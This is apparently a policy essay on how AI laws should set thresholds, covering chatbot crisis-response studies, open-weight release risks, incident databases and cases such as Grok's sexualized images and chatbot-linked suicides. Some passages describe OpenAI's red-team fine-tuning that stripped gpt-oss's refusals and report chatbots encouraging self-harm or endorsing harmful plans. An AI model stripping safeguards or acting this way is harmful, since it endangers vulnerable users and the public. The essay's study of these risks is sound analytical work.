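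800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week

200,000 × 0.0015 = 300 people a week

Most of these people would presumably have been at risk without a chatbot, so the harm it does depends on how it replies. If 1% of them get a dangerous reply, that is 12,000 people a week on ChatGPT and three on the small product. OpenAI says that an update to its model cut the rate of substandard replies about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65%. An equal cut in dangerous replies would spare 7,800 people a week on ChatGPT and about two on the small product. If the engineering costs the same at both companies, it would spare 4,000 times as many people at the larger one.

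The 0.15% is uncertain. OpenAI warns that such conversations are so rare that small changes in how they are measured can significantly change the result, and that its detection system has to tolerate some false alarms. If the estimate were a raw count of flagged users, and the system wrongly flagged one in 1,000 people who were not at risk, about 800,000 of the 1.2 million would be false alarms. The system also misses some people who are at risk.

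### Whether the rate is the same everywhere

The calculation assumes that both products attract the same kinds of people and respond to them equally well, and either assumption could be wrong. Companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner, may draw more lonely or distressed users than a general assistant that people mostly use for work. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes an analysis of 3,200 mental-health conversations with the chatbot Cleverbot, 37% of which contained messages about crises such as suicide. That figure can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 0.15%, which is a share of all users rather than of mental-health conversations. Users' ages matter too. In a survey of 3,466 American adolescents cited in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves,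 and younger respondents reported this more often.

*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) is the best comparison of safeguards. A researcher posing as a teenager raised suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and drug use with each of 25 popular chatbots. Two pediatricians then rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

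| | Companion chatbots (15) | General assistants (10) |
|---|---|---|
| Median monthly visits | 1.8 million | 152 million |
| Fully appropriate replies | 22% | 83% |
| Recognized that the teenager needed further care | 40% | 90% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific service | 11% | 73% |
| Had a published policy on self-harm | 47% | 100% |

The products with fewer visits did much worse. But they were also a different sort of product, so the study can't show whether size contributed. That would require comparing large companion apps with small ones.

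Other tests suggest that design matters more. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, fictional teenagers proposed six harmful plans to each of ten bots. The two companion bots endorsed 58% of the plans and the eight therapy bots 25%. A review of 11 studies, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, concludes that safety depends mainly on whether a chatbot was designed for clinical use, not on the underlying technology. It cites a test in which 48% of commercial apps never directed suicidal users to emergency services, and evidence that ChatGPT and Claude answered questions about the lethality of suicide methods. A large user base therefore does not guarantee good safeguards. The largest products may be improving, however. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* reports that newer chatbots respond much better than earlier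 ones when a young user says outright that he wants to die.

Suppose 2% of a companion app's 200,000 users are in crisis in a given week, and the app fails to respond appropriately to 78% of them, as the companions in the pediatricians' test did. It would mishandle 3,120 people. ChatGPT, with 0.15% of its users in crisis and the general assistants' failure rate of 17%, would mishandle 204,000. Each user of the small app would face about 60 times the risk of a mishandled crisis, but ChatGPT would still mishandle about 65 times as many people. Both totals are probably too high because the test used difficult scenarios.

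Suppose there were 100 such apps. Together they would have only 20 million users but would mishandle 312,000 people a week, more than ChatGPT does. None would come near a threshold of 45 million users. A user threshold reliably covers the largest single source of this kind of harm, but most of the harm could still come from apps below it.

### Laws that bind every operator, and a bill that doesn't

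Governor Newsom signed California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, in October 2025. The law has no size threshold, so a two-person start-up has the same duties as a company with 50 million users. It applies to anyone who offers a companion chatbot to people in the state, but excludes bots that only handle customer service. Operators must publish and follow a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, which must include referring them to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not a person. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

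SB 243 covers products based on their purpose, and the pediatricians' results suggest that purpose is a better guide to poor safeguards than any user threshold in the tens of millions. The objection to covering small products is cost, which depends on what the law requires. At OpenAI's rate, the product with 200,000 users has 300 people at risk each week, or 15,600 over a year if we count each person once per week. A crisis protocol that cost $20,000 would come to about $1.30 per person counted. An audit that cost $500,000 would come to $32 per person, compared with less than one cent at ChatGPT. It therefore makes sense to require the protocol of every service and the audit only of large ones.

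An Illinois bill, HB 4705, would instead limit its chatbot duties to larger companies. As introduced in the General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* defines a "large chatbot provider" as a company whose chatbot has at least a million monthly users and is likely to attract minors, and whose annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, is at least $25 million. Such a provider would have to publish a child-protection plan, summarize its risk assessments whenever it put a new model into the chatbot, and report a child's death or injury within 15 days.

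The user threshold is far below the Digital Services Act's 45 million, or the 25 million in Ball's draft federal statute, so it would cover many more companion apps. But the revenue condition would exempt a free app with ten million teenage users and little income. The bill's definition of child-safety risk is narrower still, because it mentions only a frontier developer's model in a chatbot that the same developer operates. Under a literal reading, a company that rents the model for its companion app could be a large chatbot provider but have no child-safety risks to put in its plan. This would leave out the kind of product that did worst in the tests, though the drafters may not have intended that.

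### Counting users

Learning their reach only after release matters less for established companies, because a new model that replaces an old one in a popular app has millions of users on its first day. The Illinois bill makes use of this by requiring the summary no later than when the new model goes into the chatbot.

A model's users are harder to count than a product's. Röttger and colleagues propose counting everyone who sends a model more than a minimum number of requests in a month. A company that runs its own app can do this easily from registered accounts, or a little less accurately from IP addresses. But a developer that rents its model to other companies can count only those companies. If 500 app makers each have 100,000 users, the developer counts 500 customers while up to 50 million people use its model.

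Röttger and colleagues propose that every sizable company offering a model report its own users, model by model, to a regulator that adds them up. Programmers who use Cursor's Composer 2 would then count toward the reach of the Kimi model it is built on. Some people would be counted twice, though the researchers expect this to make little difference. Surveys couldn't replace these reports, because most people don't know which version of a model they are using. Download counts for open-weight models couldn't either, because one copy may serve a single hobbyist or a million customers, and nobody can count the people who run a copy privately.

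Even a perfect count of users would leave out people who are affected by a model without using it. Röttger and colleagues exclude them deliberately, because otherwise the major models would reach almost everyone on the internet. The insurer's letter sorter therefore reaches only the ten people trying it out, even if it later misfiles the claims of 20,000 customers. The count also leaves out the classmate shown in a sexual deepfake, who isn't a user of the image generator.

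A law based on user numbers would also miss a model that its developer uses only internally, though models have already caused incidents during internal testing. For catastrophic risk, the Illinois bill instead covers large frontier developers, which it defines by training compute and revenue. They would have to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use at least every three months.

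### The harms that user counts track

User counts track harm best when the harm comes from ordinary use and each user faces a similar small risk. Röttger and colleagues give bias and misinformation as their main examples. A chatbot that slants its answers to a political question may sway only a few of the people who ask it, so the effect on society becomes serious only when a great many people ask. They add that such a model needn't be especially capable, and that such harm is almost certainly happening already. They don't think reach alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe.

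The harm from political bias may even grow faster than the number of users. If a slant changes the mind of one user in 1,000, a product with 185.6 million users changes about 186,000 minds, all in the same direction. Nearly a thousand products with 200,000 users each would change as many minds, but if their slants differed, much of the effect would cancel out. A threshold based on a single service's user count suits this harm well, because the danger comes partly from many people relying on the same source.

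Bad replies to people in crisis don't cancel out in this way, and the harm to each person is the same however many others use the product. Among products of the same type, user numbers are a good guide to where an audit would help the most people. But a teenager using an obscure companion app may be in more danger than one using ChatGPT, so user numbers don't reliably show which people need protection.

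## Open-weight releases: what studies of release show

With a closed model, a developer's reach and its money tend to grow together, because every user costs something to serve. If a model with 100 billion active parameters answered ten questions a day for each of 100 million people, at 1,000 tokens an answer, it would need about 5,800 chips running around the clock. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $100 million a year. A developer with that many users needs either revenue or investors willing to cover the cost.

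After an open-weight release, a developer's headcount and revenue no longer indicate its reach, because whoever downloads the model supplies the computer. A team of ten with no revenue could have 100 million users and pay nothing to serve them. The team wouldn't know who those users were and couldn't recall their copies, just as Moonshot can't recall copies of Kimi K3. Only training compute and capability would still describe the model, whoever ran it.

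The same openness has large benefits. The insurer could run its letter sorter on its own servers, so customers' letters never left the company and no supplier could raise the price or retire the model. Cursor could build a coding assistant without training a model from scratch. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes very large savings once an openly licensed model can do a given task, which also limits what closed developers can charge for that task. Researchers can examine an open model's inner workings and retrain it, whereas paid access to a closed model lets them see only its answers.

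### Marginal risk

The usual way to weigh these benefits against the dangers is to estimate *marginal risk*, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for doing this. An analyst identifies, in turn, the threat, the risk that exists without open models, the existing defenses, the evidence that open models add to the risk, how easily people could defend against the added risk, and the uncertainties and assumptions. When they applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse, they found that most had not done enough to show a marginal risk. For example, a study might show that a model can write a convincing fraudulent email without testing whether spam filters would stop it or whether fraudsters already write good ones.

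The measured effect of a release depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose fraudsters would succeed 100 times a year without AI and 300 times with the models already available, and a new release raises this to 310. The release adds 10 frauds a year if the baseline is existing models, but 210 if the baseline is no AI.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, took a similar approach in a July 2024 report that President Biden had requested in an executive order. It found too little evidence either to restrict open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to monitor the risks and build the capacity to act on them.

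That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2024, but open models have since become much more capable. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the Chinese open model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received them, at roughly $1,000 per attack. The finding comes from a test, but it shows regulators that an open model can produce a complete attack on software that millions of people use.

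A legal standard based on marginal risk can also let small increases add up to a large one. If every release may score three percentage points higher than the last on a test of dangerous knowledge, ten releases can take open models from 40% to 70% without any of them adding much. A legislature can avoid this by keeping the baseline from rising with each release. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, which the Office of Rep. Trahan published as *The Frontier Act* (2026), excludes the risk from information that is already public in similar form, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore couldn't excuse its model's answers by pointing to another model that gives the same ones. California's SB 53 has nearly the same wording.

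### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's staff tried to find out how dangerous somebody else could make gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its gpt-oss models, before the company released their weights in August 2025. People can remove the safeguards of open models, so a test of the model as released gives little evidence of what a determined attacker would have.

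The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They acted as this attacker and used OpenAI's own training methods to make versions that no longer refused requests. They then trained one version further on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles. OpenAI didn't release any of these versions.

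On biology, the altered model beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one internal test and did worse on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the altered model did about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than an open DeepSeek model that could use a browser. Extra training hardly helped with hacking. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve three-quarters of them.

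OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) shows how these results informed the decision. The company asked whether an attacker could bring the model up to "High", which is a question of absolute risk, and whether a release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models, which is a question of marginal risk. It answered no to both. Wallace and colleagues concede that the release may have added a little biological capability, and warn that a series of small steps could still bring open models to a dangerous level, as in the three-point example.

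The study probably overstates how far gpt-oss was ahead of other open models, because the researchers gave only their own model the extra training. But it may understate the risk, because they could use only 2025 training methods, while an attacker can apply 2027 methods to the same weights. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the result, though publishing the method lets others criticize it.

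The test is expensive for a small developer. Simulating an attacker with a $1 million computing budget costs about $1 million, which is 18% of the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported as V3's computing cost. If a public body ran the test instead, it would need the weights before their public release.

### Removing dangerous material before training

A cheaper precaution is to keep a model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at the nonprofit EleutherAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The models were alike except that some were trained without documents about biology that could be relevant to weapons.

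A filter first searched the documents for suspicious terms, and more than 90% passed. The strictest version removed every document with at least two of the terms, about 8% of the main training set. A more selective version used a small language model to read the flagged documents and decide which to remove. Models trained on the filtered data knew much less about the dangerous subjects and did no better than chance on one form of the test. They did as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense.

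The researchers then trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text covering the missing material, and the models still performed poorly after 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had typically failed within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and that someone who can run 100 can usually run more. They expect getting good training material to be harder than running more steps. A set of much less dangerous documents and test questions in the same field cost over $200,000 to make.

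Filtering has limits. A filtered model could still answer questions about a dangerous document when given the text, and no combination of defenses withstood every attack the researchers tried. Filtering also seems to work for facts but not for attitudes, since removing abusive text doesn't reliably stop a model from being abusive. The experiment used multiple-choice questions and small models, each trained with about 2 × 10^22 operations, less than a four-thousandth of the American threshold. A model that reasons much better might not stay as ignorant of the filtered material.

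In OpenAI's study, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a comparable model, even though the company had roughly halved the amount of some biological material in gpt-oss's training data and made no such reduction for o4-mini. Half the material may be enough for a model to learn from, in which case a rule would have to require thorough removal.

Such a rule would suit small developers unusually well. The filter used less than 1% as much computation as training. It ran for a day and a half on 80 chips, which would cost about $5,800 at $2 per chip-hour. Almost anyone who can afford to train a model can afford that, so a legislature wouldn't need to exempt small developers from the rule.

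### How far open models trail closed ones

The best closed models are still ahead of the best open ones, and several groups have measured the lag in months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), AI researcher and author Sebastian Raschka calculated how long ago a publicly available closed model had matched each leading open model's overall score on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *How far behind is open-source AI?* follows the same index back to 2024. Epoch AI uses its own index, and *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks. For hacking ability, Britain's AISI reports its test results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI made a separate estimate in October 2026.

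| Ability compared | Source | Lag of leading open models |
|---|---|---|
| General, December 2024 | *How far behind is open-source AI?* | About 10 months |
| General, mid-2026 | *How far behind is open-source AI?* | 2 to 3.5 months |
| General, average since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| General, December 2026 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | Raschka | About 3 months |
| Public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6 months |
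| Private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 8 to 10 months |
| Hacking, most of 2025 | AISI | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking, July 2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |

The lag looks longer on private benchmarks, perhaps because developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen. It grows until somebody releases a better open model, then drops in a day. The two estimates for hacking in 2026 use different tests, so they don't show that the lag grew between July and October. Raschka compares open models only with closed ones that the public can use, so the lag behind the laboratories' unreleased models must be longer.

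Open models seem to lag further behind closed models in safeguards than in capability. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of the model in Epoch's Firefox test, was only a few months behind leading closed models on hacking and biology. But GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky tasks that SaferAI set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

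### What the lag means for a threshold

A fixed capability threshold will cover open developers a few months after it covers the leaders. GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview first completed the 32-step network attack in April 2026. With a lag of six to seven months, an open model would be able to do the same by October or November, and anyone could run it without safeguards. Brundage and colleagues' one-year definition would cover that model, but a law that bound only the few most capable developers would not.

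A compute threshold might not cover a developer that catches up with the leader, because later developers can use better methods. If efficiency improves threefold a year, an ability that takes the leader 2 × 10^26 operations takes a follower about 1.2 × 10^26 six months later. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the follower needs only 6 × 10^25, which is below the American threshold.

The lag also limits what safeguards on closed models can achieve. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that whether Anthropic should restrict Mythos was no longer worth disputing, because freely available models were catching up. But even a short delay can be valuable. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives a very rough estimate of $68 billion in harm a year. At that rate, keeping Mythos Preview's abilities from the public for six and a half months would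 avoid about $37 billion in harm.

The value of the delay before open models catch up depends on how defenders use it. Software makers who get early access can find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good model. AISI warns that the shrinking lag leaves them less time to do so, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Duties on the leading developers therefore give defenders time to prepare, but a legislature that relies on these duties also needs a plan for when open models catch up.

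### Exempt, treat alike, or ask more

Supporters of lighter rules for open developers argue that ordinary safety laws don't fit them. In *Supporting Openness & Safety*, Slater (2026) objects that many proposals assume one company controls a product's distribution and everything that happens afterward. He credits open-source developers with persuading California legislators to correct several such mismatches. SB 1047, for example, required a means of shutting a model down, but its sponsor narrowed the requirement to copies under the developer's control. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* goes further, proposing a legal safe harbor for open weights.

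Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer that publishes its model's weights, architecture and instructions for use under a free and open-source license doesn't have to prepare the usual technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, developers don't qualify for this exemption if they charge for the model, forbid commercial use or limit the number of users. The exemption also doesn't apply to models that pose systemic risk, so the developer of an open model trained with more than 10^25 operations has the same duties as a closed competitor.

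California and New York make no exception for open-weight models, but the same duties protect the public less when a model is open. If the developer of a closed model learns of an incident, it can block the user and change the model. The developer of an open model may never hear of the incident, and even if it does, it can only publish a better version and hope that people switch.

The main argument for requiring more of open developers before release is that harm from an open model can last longer. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of enabling crimes that cost $100 million a month. If the model is closed, the developer notices and fixes the problem after a month, so the expected harm is $2 million. If it is open, the crimes continue for perhaps two years until defenses catch up, and the expected harm is $48 million. A test that would catch the problem half the time is therefore worth $1 million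 for the closed model and $24 million for the open one. If the test costs $5 million, a developer should run it before an open release but not before a closed one.

The $5 million would achieve little if an equally capable open model were already available, because criminals would use that one instead. *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracked 324 open models, of which only 23 had set a new record for open models. A legislature could require expensive tests only of releases that would advance the abilities of open models in some dangerous subject, and add a fixed capability threshold so that small advances can't add up unnoticed. This would be far less of a burden than testing every release, and the requirement wouldn't depend on the developer's size.

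Commercial interests influence all sides of the debate. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) points out that the big American laboratories are raising alarms while cheaper Chinese open models are taking away their commercial advantage. In the summer of 2026, Nvidia, which sells chips to the companies that run open models, joined Microsoft and more than 250 other organizations in signing a letter that defended open weights and asked for targeted measures instead of sweeping restrictions. Masnick (2026) recounts that OpenAI and Google signed only after their absence drew attention. Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, had not signed when he wrote. He accuses it of opposing a ban in name while favoring restrictions that would remove what makes open models useful. These interests are a good reason to ask everyone for evidence,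 but they don't show who is right about the risk.

### Who answers for a modified model

If somebody removes an open model's safeguards and a third person uses the result to commit a crime, a law could hold the original developer, the modifier or the company hosting the modified copy responsible. The developer can't undo others' changes to its model, but it can foresee that someone will try to remove the safeguards, because people have published "uncensored" versions of many open models. It would therefore be fair to require the developer to test the model before release as though its safeguards were already gone, as OpenAI did. Making the developer liable for every later crime would be much harsher, and few small developers would release anything.

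Whoever modifies a model knows what they changed, so it makes sense to hold them responsible for the change. The European rule holds them responsible only when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. OpenAI imagined an attacker with a $1 million budget, which would buy 500,000 chip-hours at $2 each. Training gpt-oss-120b took about 2.1 million chip-hours, so even this expensive attempt to make the model dangerous would use less than a quarter of the original compute and stay below the European threshold.

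A better test would be based on what the modification does. Anyone who distributes a version of a model with its safeguards removed, or with a new dangerous ability, could have duties however little computation the change took. Researchers who alter a model privately to study it would be exempt because they don't distribute it. The rule would still be hard to enforce against an anonymous hobbyist with no money, so requiring hosting companies to take down such versions when they learn of them would help. People would keep the copies they had already downloaded, but new ones would be harder to find.

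### The SAFE AI Act draft

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published an outline on November 19, 2026 and the draft text on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Representative Celeste Maloy says that companies should be able to show they have done their homework before their most powerful systems go into wide use. The draft would let the Secretary of Commerce block a release. That power suits open weights better than a power to suspend a model later, since the government can't suspend copies on other people's computers.

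The same power would threaten open developers more than closed ones. A closed developer could answer an objection by limiting who may use the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. An open developer could not, so a strict regulator could in effect ban open releases above some level of ability without a vote in Congress. Supporters of open weights would want the statute to specify what evidence the Secretary needs and to require a comparison with models already available.

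The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. For open-weight models, the rule would need to specify whether the original developer is liable for the actions of a modified copy. If so, a small developer could owe more than it could ever pay because of a change it didn't know about.

Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three federal bills, but criticize it for being slow. The Secretary's emergency powers would begin almost at once, but most other measures would start after 18 months, or in mid-2028 if Congress passed the bill in January 2027. With a lag of three to seven months, open models as capable as the best public closed models of December 2026 would appear between March and July 2027, about a year before most of the rules took effect. When the outline appeared, Representative Don Beyer said the sponsors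 were still asking experts for advice, so these provisions may change.

### Models released abroad

According to the Manhattan Institute, developers around the world now use open models from Chinese laboratories by default. American and European laws can formally apply to these laboratories. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers any company that puts a model on the European market. But a fine works only against a developer with property or customers in the place that imposes it, and a Beijing laboratory that gives its weights away may have neither.

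Domestic law can more easily reach the companies that run foreign models. Even at half a byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, or about 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few people own that many chips, so most will use K3 through a hosting company, which a legislature could require to keep records and block dangerous requests. Such a rule would cover the great majority of ordinary users, but it wouldn't stop a small criminal group from renting 18 chips for about $36 an hour and running its own copy, because the company renting out the chips usually can't see what runs on them.

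Foreign releases also affect what a government gains by restricting its own developers. By Raschka's calculation, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was about six months behind the closed leaders in December 2026, while the foreign model Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind. Blocking Ergo would therefore have denied people little capability, unless it was unusually strong in some dangerous subject. If an American company were about to release weights more capable than any available from abroad, blocking them would delay attackers everywhere until a foreign developer caught up.

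## Incident records: which developers the harms come from

If small developers had caused almost none of the harm so far, exempting them would look fairly safe. Several public databases now list thousands of incidents involving AI, and many entries name the developer. The databases show quite well what kinds of harm occur, but they are a poor guide to which developers cause most of it.

### How an incident gets into a database

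Most entries in AI incident records begin with a news story. Anyone can submit one to the nonprofit-run AI Incident Database (AIID), and an editor decides whether it describes a new incident or adds to an existing one. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, has a more automated monitor. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor uses a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event.

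*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged these two sources with a third, the AIAAIC Repository. Removing duplicates left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026, covering every sort of AI, including self-driving cars and facial recognition. The researchers could compare 1,901 of them with American securities filings, and the companies involved had themselves reported only 33 of these incidents.

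The databases' contents depend on a few people's interests. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that seven submitters had supplied more than 70% of the AIID's incidents. In the three months to July 2026, the AIID added 148 incidents, at least 15 of which concern Kosovo, a country of about 1.6 million people. AIID editor Daniel Atherton had noticed reports of faked election videos there and searched backward through the local press. In *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), he warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

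The press's preference for famous companies distorts comparisons of large and small developers more than any other bias in the incident databases. Suppose a famous chatbot seriously harms 1,000 people a year, and a hundred obscure ones together harm another 1,000. If journalists report 5% of the first group and 0.5% of the second, the databases will gain 50 incidents for the famous chatbot and five for all the others. The famous chatbot will look ten times as harmful as the rest combined, though the true totals are equal.

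The databases also lack usage figures. If ChatGPT had 4,000 times as many users as a smaller product and 400 times as many recorded incidents, it would have a tenth as many recorded incidents per user. Nobody can do this calculation for most small products, because their makers don't publish user counts.

### Counts by developer

Most incidents with a known culprit involve large companies. Allmendinger and colleagues found that Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft accounted for 76% of the 1,901 incidents they matched to filings with the American securities regulator. OpenAI doesn't file with the regulator, so it wasn't in that group, but it was linked to more incidents than any company that does file, except Alphabet.

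The other 6,771 incidents involve no company that files with the regulator, but they aren't all the work of small actors. Some involve OpenAI, TikTok, Anthropic or X, and many have no known culprit.

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied the 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) as of March 2025. In 35% of them, a company from the paper's list of 16 large technology firms had developed or deployed the system. The list includes Tesla, whose car crashes account for 41 incidents and are not evidence about language models. In 9.4% of incidents, neither the developer nor the deployer was known, and four-fifths of these involved deepfakes.

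MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which sorts the AIID's entries with a language model, ranks OpenAI first and Meta second among named developers. But almost half of the incidents have no known developer. If 40% of incidents came from large developers, 15% from small ones and 45% from unknown ones, large developers could account for anywhere from 40% to 85% of incidents.

Some kinds of developers are probably more likely than others to go unidentified. Of the 11 chatbot incidents in Atherton's roundup, at least eight name ChatGPT or the GPT-4o model behind it. Of the 12 incidents involving sexual images, two name xAI's Grok, and at least six name no product. A family suing over a chatbot can identify it from the conversations on the dead person's phone, but a girl whose classmates pass around a fake nude usually can't tell what made it. The record therefore probably undercounts small image tools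 in particular.

Weighting incidents by severity can't yet make up for these gaps. In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated the severity of ten incidents. Their agreement scored only 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The sample is small, but the result suggests that two analysts could rank developers differently from the same reports.

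### Mandatory reports, which the public can't read

Compulsory reporting would avoid the press's bias, at least among companies that have to report. But California's emergency office receives SB 53 reports confidentially, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. From 2027 it must publish a yearly summary of anonymized, combined incidents, so readers won't be able to sort them by developer. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the law, the summary must also leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

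Allmendinger and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Outsiders therefore can't yet get figures from either regime.

Even if every incident report were published, the reports would leave out most harm. Atherton told Time that press reports capture only a fraction of the harm people experience, and Time added that the compulsory schemes cover only the most serious incidents. SB 53 also requires reports only from frontier developers, so its records can't be used to compare them with smaller developers.

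### Harms from small actors

"Nudify" services turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. Richards and colleagues describe two cases from 2023, one in the Spanish town of Almendralejo and one at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey. In both, someone circulated fake nudes of girls. The New Jersey police struggled because nobody could provide the images.

San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify sites in August 2024, and said the sites had drawn 200 million visits in six months. In 2025 the publication *Indicator* estimated that 85 such sites together earned up to $36 million a year, or about $420,000 each, which is less than a thousandth of California's revenue threshold for large developers. The operators can also be hard to find. When a New Jersey teenager sued over the service ClothOff in October 2025, the defendant was a company in the British Virgin Islands.

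Criminal law can be used against people who spread sexual deepfakes, with no threshold for developer size, training compute or deployment reach. The AI Incident Database's new entries include two prosecutions under the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images without the consent of the person shown.

Chai, a small company whose app lets people talk to invented characters, had about five million users in 2023. That March, the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man had killed himself after six weeks of conversations with one of the characters. His widow blamed the chatbot. Chai had built it by fine-tuning GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters from EleutherAI. Training GPT-J on about 400 billion tokens took roughly 1.5 × 10^22 operations, less than a six-thousandth of the American threshold. Chai both modified and deployed the model, and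 was the only party that could see the conversations. It added a crisis message after the death.

In 2024 Character.AI had only about 130 employees but some 20 million monthly users. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself that February after months of talking to its characters, and his mother sued the company in October. Character.AI barred minors from open-ended conversations in November 2025 and agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others. The AIID has since added an entry on an allegation that the company's chatbots exposed an 11-year-old to sexual and violent content.

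The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, counted 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. The count doesn't show which models made them. The foundation reported in 2023 that offenders favored open-weight image models, which they could run privately. A start-up and its academic partners released the best known of these, Stable Diffusion, in 2022. It took about 5 × 10^22 operations to train.

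Nobody can withdraw the copies that offenders already have, so the developers were best placed to act before release. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University found that the dataset used to train Stable Diffusion linked to more than 1,000 known abuse images. Removing those links from the dataset would have cost very little compared with training the model.

### Harms from large developers

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The same company owned X and Grok's developer, xAI, so it could have made Grok refuse the requests from the start, as it later did for many of them.

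Grok made the same kind of images as the nudify sites, but inside an app that hundreds of millions of people already used. Since 2023, X had been subject to the heaviest duties of the EU's Digital Services Act, including the duty to assess a critical new feature before launch. That same January, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had complied. A threshold based on reach had therefore covered the right company for years, but the duties it triggered didn't prevent the harm.

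Several families have sued OpenAI over suicides. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, filed the first widely reported case in August 2025 and alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. Lawyers filed seven more suits that November, four of them over deaths. A more recent entry in the AI Incident Database's *Chatbot developers* list reports similar allegations by the parents of a 15-year-old in Lebanon. Courts have yet to settle most of these claims.

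Some complaints against OpenAI concern what it did with information that a smaller company might never have had. The AI Incident Database lists an allegation that OpenAI failed to alert Canadian police after its systems flagged a user's violent chats months before a school shooting in British Columbia. Chai could hardly have faced that complaint because it had no comparable monitoring.

Monitoring also affects which cases of state-linked misuse enter the record. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese government had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organizations, and that a few of the attempts had succeeded. Atherton's roundup includes China-linked accounts that used ChatGPT in covert campaigns about American AI policy.

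The public knows about spies misusing AI models mainly because the developers of closed models looked for such misuse and published what they found. A spy who runs an open-weight model on his own computers leaves its developer no log. The lack of similar reports about small developers of open-weight models is therefore weak evidence that nobody misuses their models.

### The agents that broke into other companies

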